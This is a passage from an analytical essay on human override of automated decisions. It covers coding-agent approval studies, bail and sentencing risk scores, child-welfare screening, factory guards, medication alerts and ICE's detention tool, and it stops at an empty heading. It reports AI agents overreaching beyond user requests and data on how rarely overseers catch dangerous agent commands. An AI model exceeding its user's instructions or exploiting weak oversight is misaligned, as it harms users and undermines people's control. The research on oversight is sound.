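People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common and written in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action one at a time blocked about 60 percent of the seven. The gap between 60 and 14 percent fits the idea that people stop looking for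 errors when errors are rare, though the wording of the requests may explain much of it.

Commands can be very hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

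Careful people also often approve actions without scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well have made themselves sound more careful than they are.

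Some of these users have switched from reviewing each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's usage data, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Stopping an agent when it goes wrong is a reasonable way to supervise it, as long as a single command can't do the damage.

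### Whether a failed override is worse than none

Some critics think that requiring an override does harm if overseers miss many errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed about 40 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight they require. Worse, in Green's view, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for them. Crootof and colleagues, who draw on Green's survey, describe a related problem they call the MABA-MABA trap, the mistake of expecting an added human to make up for a machine's weaknesses.

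TechDispatch warns that an organisation that counts on overseers to catch errors may test its system less thoroughly and put off repairs. The paper's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to do so.

This claim can be made more exact. Let *k* be the share of a system's errors that the overseer catches. Let *e₀* be the system's error rate if its makers had no overseer to rely on, and *e₁* the higher rate if they relax because there is one. The errors that get past the overseer come to *e₁*(1 − *k*), so the override leaves people worse off when

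*e₁* / *e₀* > 1 / (1 − *k*).

The experiments give some values for *k*, taking a correct final answer despite a wrong output as a catch:

| Who checked | Wrong outputs caught | Rise in system errors that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 16% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 83% |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 67% | about 200% |

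These figures are rough because they weight all errors equally and leave out the correct outputs that overseers wrongly change. Still, they suggest that Green's argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. If overseers are as weak as Anthropic's testers, a developer who tests slightly less carefully makes things worse overall, whereas with the knee clinicians the system's error rate would have to triple to cancel the benefit of oversight.

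The evidence that makers relax comes from cases, such as Watson and the 737 MAX, rather than measurements. These cases show that false assurance happens, but not how often, or how much of it a legal requirement adds. The AI Act also removes one incentive to relax, because under the draft guidelines a provider can't get a lighter classification by adding a human. It seems that a required override can be worse than none where overseers catch very little, but that nobody has shown this for oversight requirements in general.

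TechDispatch quotes Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for overseers who absorb the blame, as arguing that the arrangement protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish discusses an Air France crash in which the crew had to take over from the automation in an emergency, and argues that people do badly at this kind of handover. A law that names someone as the safeguard against errors they could not realistically catch harms that person, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

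A weak override may also be worth keeping for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human, and correcting mistakes is only one. A person may also be there to slow a decision down or to treat the people it affects with dignity. A benefits office might reasonably want claimants to deal with a person, even one who seldom changes the result. It should then state that purpose and not count the person as a check on the system's accuracy.

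### What helps

Defenders of oversight reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs, and some evidence supports them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and people in autonomous cars who stepped in when the car got into danger. But it also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

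Explanations have generally done badly, and they can make a wrong output look well founded. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* covers a study in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that biased AI predictions did to clinicians' accuracy. In a 2021 experiment that TechDispatch describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly worse.

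There is less evidence for training than its popularity suggests. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether they would have lost more without it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without measuring how well they worked, although some individual experiments do test them.

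Withholding doubtful advice looks more promising. Wang and colleagues found a range of AI outputs for knee scans in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. From the existing readings, they estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would cut automation bias by 41.7 percent, but nobody has yet shown that clinicians would behave as the estimate assumes. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reached a compatible result by simulation. Withholding advice helped when the human was better than the AI, but showing everything worked better when the AI was better, so a hospital would have to keep measuring the performance of both.

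Lower workload should help too, but probably less than people hope. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much chance to build up. Yan also tried to reduce the number of requests by having one group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. This group answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly said yes when the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

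The kind of decision overseers review may matter more than how often they review one. Anthropic's users reject only 3 percent of an agent's requests to carry out a single action, but 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting. Many of those rejected plans surely reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error. But a plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted. That is difficult to do with a single shell command, especially after reviewing dozens of others.

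## When overriding makes decisions worse

An overseer who questions more of a system's outputs will catch more errors but also reverse more correct outputs. Whether the overrides help on balance depends on how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and on how often the system is wrong.

### How good an overseer has to be

Take yes-or-no decisions, where reversing a wrong output always puts it right and reversing a correct one always makes it wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the system's outputs is wrong, and the overseer reverses a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones. If all errors cost the same, overriding helps only when

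*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The left side is the share of decisions that the overseer corrects, and the right side is the share that the overseer makes wrong. Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 5 percent of them wrong. The loan officer who checks them reverses 60 percent of the wrong decisions and 4 percent of the correct ones. She fixes 300 of the 500 wrong decisions but reverses 380 of the 9,500 correct ones, so the bank ends up with 580 errors instead of 500.

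The same condition can be written as *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 5 percent error rate, an overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one. The loan officer is 15 times as likely. Her overrides would help if the system were worse, and would do more harm if it were better:

| System's error rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Net change | *h*/*f* must exceed |
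|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 320 | 880 fewer | 4 |
| 10% | 600 | 360 | 240 fewer | 9 |
| 5% | 300 | 380 | 80 more | 19 |
| 1% | 60 | 396 | 336 more | 99 |

A bank that buys a more accurate system and keeps the same officer can therefore turn a useful override into a harmful one, even if the officer performs as well as before. In practice *h* would probably fall too, since the errors a good system still makes are likely to be the hard ones.

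Some overseers pass this test comfortably. The AI in Wang and colleagues' knee-scan experiment had a 9 percent error rate, so the clinicians needed a ratio of about 10. Their ratio was at least 30, because they caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors and their overall accuracy implies they reversed no more than one or two percent of its correct diagnoses.

Errors seldom cost the same, however. Let *A* be the average cost of an error the overseer removes and *B* the average cost of one the overseer adds. Overriding helps when

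*e*·*h*·*A* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*B*.

The loan officer's overrides are worth having if the errors she removes cost at least 27 percent more, on average, than the ones she adds. That could easily be true at a bank, because a large loan that goes bad may lose the bank far more than it would have earned from a good applicant it turned away.

Coding agents are a more extreme case. Suppose that *h* is 13.6 percent, as for Anthropic's testers, and, pessimistically, that users wrongly refuse 3 percent of harmless requests. By a plain count of errors, the user's veto would help only if more than about 18 percent of requests were dangerous, which they surely are not. But refusing a harmless command costs a minute or two, and approving a dangerous one can cost a database. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the veto would still pay as long as a dangerous command did more than about 220 times as much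 damage as a needless refusal. (None of this counts the user's time, which is a large part of the real cost.)

### Bail judges who depart from a risk score

Much of the field evidence on mistaken overrides comes from American courts, where judges have received scores from statistical tools for years. Most of these tools are little more than checklists that add up points for things like earlier convictions. They are far simpler than current AI, so the results are better evidence of how people use the power to override than of how accurate a modern system would be.

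After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

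Judging whether those overrides were mistakes requires knowing what the defendants would have done if released, but a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The same problem arises whenever a decision prevents the outcome needed to evaluate it. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have worked, and a bank never finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

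Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and the conduct of their defendants shows how nearly the whole group behaves on release. The researchers drew a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how defendants would have behaved if the judges had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

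The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge may override a tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers. Matching the release rates keeps that leniency from counting against her, so the comparison tests only whether she was better or worse than the tool at identifying risky defendants.

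About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent of those they did release. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the defendants the judges jailed were, on average, less likely to misbehave than those they released. The gap is about as large as the uncertainty in the estimate, so I would not rely on it.

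The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates would not have identified them. Gender, politics and experience on the bench would not have either. Police work was the only background that predicted results, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Skill also lasted, since a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every setting, because the effect of oversight depends on who does the overriding.

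They also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who overrode more often made worse hires. If the managers had overridden mainly because they knew something useful about the applicants, those who overrode most should not have done worse. Among the bail judges, by contrast, frequent overriding was associated with neither good nor bad results. A high override rate is a reason to look more closely at someone's decisions, but not proof that the decisions are bad.

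### Overrides that serve another goal

Calling an override a mistake assumes that the overseer and the system have the same goal. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, in the hope of keeping low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cutoff score for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of them, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

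Part of the reason was how judges treated young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores. But courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame for what they do. The scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

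If reoffending is all that matters, many of those lenient sentences were errors. The judges presumably would disagree, and it's hard to say they were wrong. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Nobody can assign a value to *f* without first deciding how to weigh less incarceration against longer sentences for the young.

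This defence is weaker for the bail judges, because the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing a narrower aim, such as preventing violent crime. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only new violent offences, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

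The best field evidence in favour of override comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records on the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong.

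In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose recalculated score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 percent of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, screeners were about as likely to investigate it whatever score the tool displayed, even if the score was off by more than 12 points. They seem to have noticed the danger from other information.

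Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, but they also declined 34 percent of all reports with that label. Overseers who reverse wrong outputs only slightly more often than correct ones will fail the test above unless the system is wrong very often. This may be too harsh on the screeners, because a correctly calculated score does not always lead to the correct decision. The county did not expect them to follow the tool in every case, since a call may contain information that the records lack.

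De-Arteaga and colleagues had one measure of the children's actual situation, which was whether a social worker decided to open a case for the family after an investigation. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those the tool had underrated and 15 percent of the others. The screeners had evidently picked out families who needed help. Nobody knows how many such families were among the reports the screeners declined, and the same problem arises with bail.

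### Why some overseers do better

The clearest difference between the screeners and the bail judges is what they knew. The screeners had the call itself and could open the county's records, including the data the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool was in use, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a short report containing the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

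Extra information helps people only if they can tell which parts matter. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about what they considered when setting money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

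Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew better. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

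Overseers often get poor and one-sided feedback on their decisions. A judge may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by someone she released, but she won't find out that someone she jailed would have been harmless. Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed mentioned this imbalance. Overseers who get this kind of feedback are more likely to learn caution than accuracy, and there is little reason to expect their judgement to improve just because they have been overriding a system for ten years.

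Incentives have a similar effect. In June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, which many judges had already been using. The recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the most likely explanation is that judges can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if a defendant whom the tool recommended for release commits a crime.

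Public scrutiny can change how often people override without making them any better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

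### Whether oversight makes decisions fairer

Supporters of override often argue that people will make automated decisions fairer as well as more accurate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three versions of this claim in the literature. The first is that a person may correct a system's bias, and the second is that a person can be held accountable, which software cannot. The third is that a person can show empathy. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings at home can give the student more time. Corrêa and colleagues think the AI Act only partly supports these aims because, for example, it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight.

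The evidence on bias is mixed, and some of the most troubling findings come from Kentucky, where a 2011 law let judges depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) examined 383,080 initial bail decisions about male defendants from 2009 to 2013 and found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones. For low-risk defendants, most of the growth in the racial gap came from differences between judges, since those in whiter counties adopted the new policy more readily. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap that had not existed before the law remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and accounted for charges and criminal history.

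Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia study, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. The duty to give a reason evidently did not prevent this. The Intercept also reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Overrides in Kentucky also prevented most of the increase in releases that the reform could have produced. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

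More recent figures from New York City look similar. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) reports that from 2021 to 2023 the city's tool recommended release without bail or other conditions for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies, and judges granted it to 25 percent. Across all charges, the tool recommended such release at similar rates for each racial group, but *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) notes that judges departed from its advice inconsistently across races.

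Full automation would not have removed the disparities in Kentucky, because Black and white defendants already had different risk scores. Overseers elsewhere have done better. About a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm would have, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool's introduction did not significantly change racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues, who also studied child-welfare screening, found that workers' overrides reduced racial disparities compared with the algorithm alone.

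In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending professionals made less accurate decisions by departing from the AI's grades, and they still adopted its bias in favor of men.

Evidence from Virginia gives some support to the argument from empathy. Judges there spared many young people a sentence that the scores would have recommended. But in the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

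## How overriding becomes routine

Bail judges and child-welfare screeners overrode their tools one case at a time, but in some workplaces people bypass a safeguard so often that they no longer treat it as a decision. Typically, the safeguard slows the work or raises false alarms, and someone finds a quick way around it. Nothing bad follows, colleagues copy the workaround, and supervisors who see it every day stop asking about it. The best records of this come from factories and hospitals, which had override functions for decades before any law about AI.

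### Defeated guards on German machines

Many factory machines have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens its door. Workers can defeat the switch, for instance by bridging its contacts, and run the machine with the door open. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied this practice for Germany's accident insurers. They surveyed 940 people connected with metalworking firms, about two-thirds of them safety inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated nearly 37 percent of guards, permanently or temporarily.

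Inspectors also filled in detailed questionnaires on about 200 cases, and these show how the habit forms. The guards often blocked the operator's view of the work or slowed it down. Among machines whose guards workers had defeated for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40 percent had no safe way to do the job. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average and usually required no special tool. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means to defeat the guard.

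Working without the guard usually caused no harm. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2, and only 7 percent of operators felt unsafe at the machine. Apfeld and colleagues explain that people who have done something a thousand times without harm come to believe it never causes harm. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on these machines, not all of them because of the missing guard.

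Employers and colleagues made it easier to keep defeating guards. About 60 percent of operators reported that their firm tolerated the practice, 14 percent that it expected it, and 10 percent that colleagues put strong pressure on them. When workers defeated a guard for one particular task, they left it defeated during normal operation in 69 percent of cases, although they could nearly always have restored it quickly.

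A later survey by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27 percent of machines, and most thought the problem had shrunk over ten years. But the new survey covered all industries, and its figure for wood and metal firms was almost 40 percent. (The older survey counted guards and the newer one machines, so neither comparison is exact.)

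Half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated guard. In firms where superiors tolerated the practice, 37 percent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. Part of that gap exists because a firm where nobody defeats guards can't have such an accident. Still, a manager who tolerates the practice probably also encourages it.

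### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order and may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these dismissals. Clinicians dismissed between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of the dismissals appropriate. Both figures depended heavily on the type of alert:

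| Type of alert | Alerts dismissed | Dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The results vary partly because each study set its own review criteria. The most common reasons clinicians gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but they are also easy to pick from a menu.

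False alarms are a major reason overriding becomes routine. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Across all patients, clinicians dismissed 95 percent of alerts, and for 38 percent the hospitals had no reason on record. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant, though the study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed. Some alerts also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to prompt a medication review at admission but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

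According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), bad alerts get clinicians into the habit of dismissing all alerts, which leads them to overlook some that could have prevented harm. Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys provide some evidence for this. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who had seen more than 20 such alerts dismissed 90.5 percent of them, while those who had seen fewer dismissed 70 percent on average. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled dismissals appropriate. The prescribers who saw more alerts may have had different patients, which could also explain the gap.

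People don't always override an alert more often as it repeats, however. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on an alert that fires only when a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain common painkillers. Clinicians dismissed between 34 and 40 percent of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend, so a selective alert seems able to keep people's attention for years.

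### The death at Vanderbilt

An elderly woman with bleeding in the brain entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on December 24, 2017. Two days later, staff took her to radiology for a scan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the scanning staff could not monitor a sedated patient and asked for a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit. The nurse who took the request was already on her way to another job in the emergency room.

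Hospitals keep many drugs in automated cabinets. Nurses normally open the patient's profile and pick from the drugs listed there, but they can use an override to get others. One nurse couldn't find Versed in her patient's profile, so she used the override. While talking to a trainee, she typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

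Nobody watched the patient after the injection. WBIR reported that staff moved her into the scanner and did not immediately notice that she had lost consciousness. Her heart stopped. According to ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, staff revived her too late to prevent brain death, and she died after doctors withdrew life support.

Vanderbilt said, as Commins reported, that a staff member had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms". That is true, but such bypasses may have been routine. The nurse told Tennessee's nursing board in 2021 that staff overrode the cabinets every day and could not get a bag of fluids without doing so. She was defending herself, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide the following year. But *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the independent safety body ISMP, argues that the same type of error could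 happen anywhere, given weaknesses common in hospitals and especially in their use of these cabinets.

If the nurse's description is right, the override had stopped working as a warning. A nurse who uses it once a year will probably slow down and read the label, but one who uses it for fluids has no reason to treat the next use differently. The override was still defensible, because a patient could die in an emergency if the cabinet never dispensed unlisted drugs.

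### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals also restrict who may open a patient's record, and most need a way round the restriction for emergencies. Security specialists call this break-glass access, after the fire alarm. Staff usually get access at once, and the system logs it for someone to review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions, and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Frequent use also defeats the review meant to make emergency access safe. A privacy officer can ask 20 people a month why they broke the glass, but not thousands, so a nosy employee's look at a neighbour's record can go unnoticed among the legitimate uses.

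Most of those staff were presumably treating patients. Hospital work is hard to predict, and when an access rule doesn't anticipate how a ward works, staff have to override it to provide ordinary care. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the same research, notes that designers had proposed many access models but published little on what healthcare requires of them.

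### The US immigration detention tool

People in factories and hospitals mostly override systems to get their work done. Staff at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also overrode a tool because they disagreed with its purpose. Since 2012 the agency has used the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores each arrested person's risk of flight and danger to the public and recommends whether to detain or release them. Officers can object to a recommendation in writing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that the Obama administration introduced the tool to curb detention and that the officers' union opposed it.

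ICE staff overrode nearly 22 percent of the risk assessment tool's decisions in its first year, according to a government review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. ICE then changed the algorithm to put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people scored as low risk. This brought the tool's decisions closer to those of staff, and the override rate fell to 7.6 percent. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) cites a January 2014 memo that gave fewer overrides as an aim of the change.

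Officers were still more likely to object to a low risk score than to a high one. Koulish and Calvo compared two versions of the tool, one in use around the 2012 election and the other before the 2016 election. With the earlier version, officers objected in 32.6 percent of cases that it scored as a low security risk and 17.8 percent of those it scored as high. With the later version, the figures were 20.3 and 1.7 percent.

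On Monday, September 26, 2016, the union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the 44 days around that date, officers objected in 1,319 of 5,060 low-risk cases, or 26 percent. On the Tuesday after the endorsement they objected in 43.5 percent, and on the Wednesday in 53.1 percent. The tool had not changed, and the people under arrest are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in two days.

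Supervisors also overrode the tool more often after Trump took office. Koulish and Evans found that in February 2017 they overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people who posed a low risk to public safety, and in May almost 40 percent. In June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, and the override rate dropped. Koulish and Evans attribute the overrides to officers' bias towards detention. But the new administration had also begun to enforce immigration law regardless of risk, so some supervisors may have been following policy.

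Even before then, supervisors rarely used their discretion to release people. In 454,891 final decisions between 2012 and 2016, they detained 368,042 people without bond, or 81 percent. They released 36,869 and offered bond to the rest. The share detained without bond rose from 73 percent in the first period of the study to 92 percent in the last.

The tool still had some influence. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that removing the release recommendation cut releases from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers had been able to override the tool easily to detain someone, but after the change supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who still ordered a release.

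In 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3 percent of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, or 11,754 of 339,478, according to HSToday's account of an inspector general's report. In 190 of 266 sampled cases, staff had not sufficiently justified the release. Because ICE had spent years editing out the recommendations that its staff disliked, the low override rate may not mean that the tool was accurate or the staff passive.

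### Telling a bad system from bad overriding

A high override rate alone can't show whether the system or the people are at fault. Suppose two hospital wards each receive 1,000 alerts, 900 false and 100 real, and each dismisses 900. Their override rates are the same, but staff on the north ward read the alerts, while staff on the south ward dismiss nine in ten without looking.

| | North ward | South ward |
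|---|---|---|
| False alerts dismissed | 880 | 810 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Dismissals that were appropriate | 98% | 90% |
| Accepted alerts that were real | 80% | 10% |

Both wards have a bad alert system, and staff on the south ward also override alerts blindly. A reviewer who samples only dismissals would find 98 percent appropriate on one ward and 90 percent on the other, and might well approve of both. The difference is obvious only in the alerts that staff accepted. When people override blindly, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of outputs that are wrong, so careless staff look good if the system is bad enough. The appropriateness figures that Poly and colleagues collected cover only dismissed alerts, so even the high ones are weak evidence of careful judgement.

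If people are using judgement, the override rate should vary with the facts of the case. Clinicians dismissed the genetic painkiller alert for 60 percent of patients who had taken such drugs before and only 4 percent of those who had not, which suggests that they were considering the individual patient. At ICE, however, the rate jumped with a political endorsement. A sudden change in the rate while the system and the cases stay much the same is a strong sign that something other than the cases is driving the overrides.

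Comparing individuals' override rates is less reliable, as it was with the bail judges. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who most often dismissed drug-interaction warnings, and reviewers still judged 68 percent of those overrides appropriate.

Another test is to repair the system and see whether people stop overriding it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, and clinicians accepted the new ones more readily. Redesign may also help in factories, since *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most cases of defeated machine guards to deficiencies in how the machine protects its users.

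Overrides also fall when an organisation changes the system to agree with the people overriding it. ICE judged its tool partly by how often staff departed from its recommendations, and Koulish and Evans object that this left no outside standard for whether they were right. Before an organisation can count a falling override rate as an improvement, it needs an independent measure, such as what happened to patients or whether released people came to their hearings.

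### What carries over to AI

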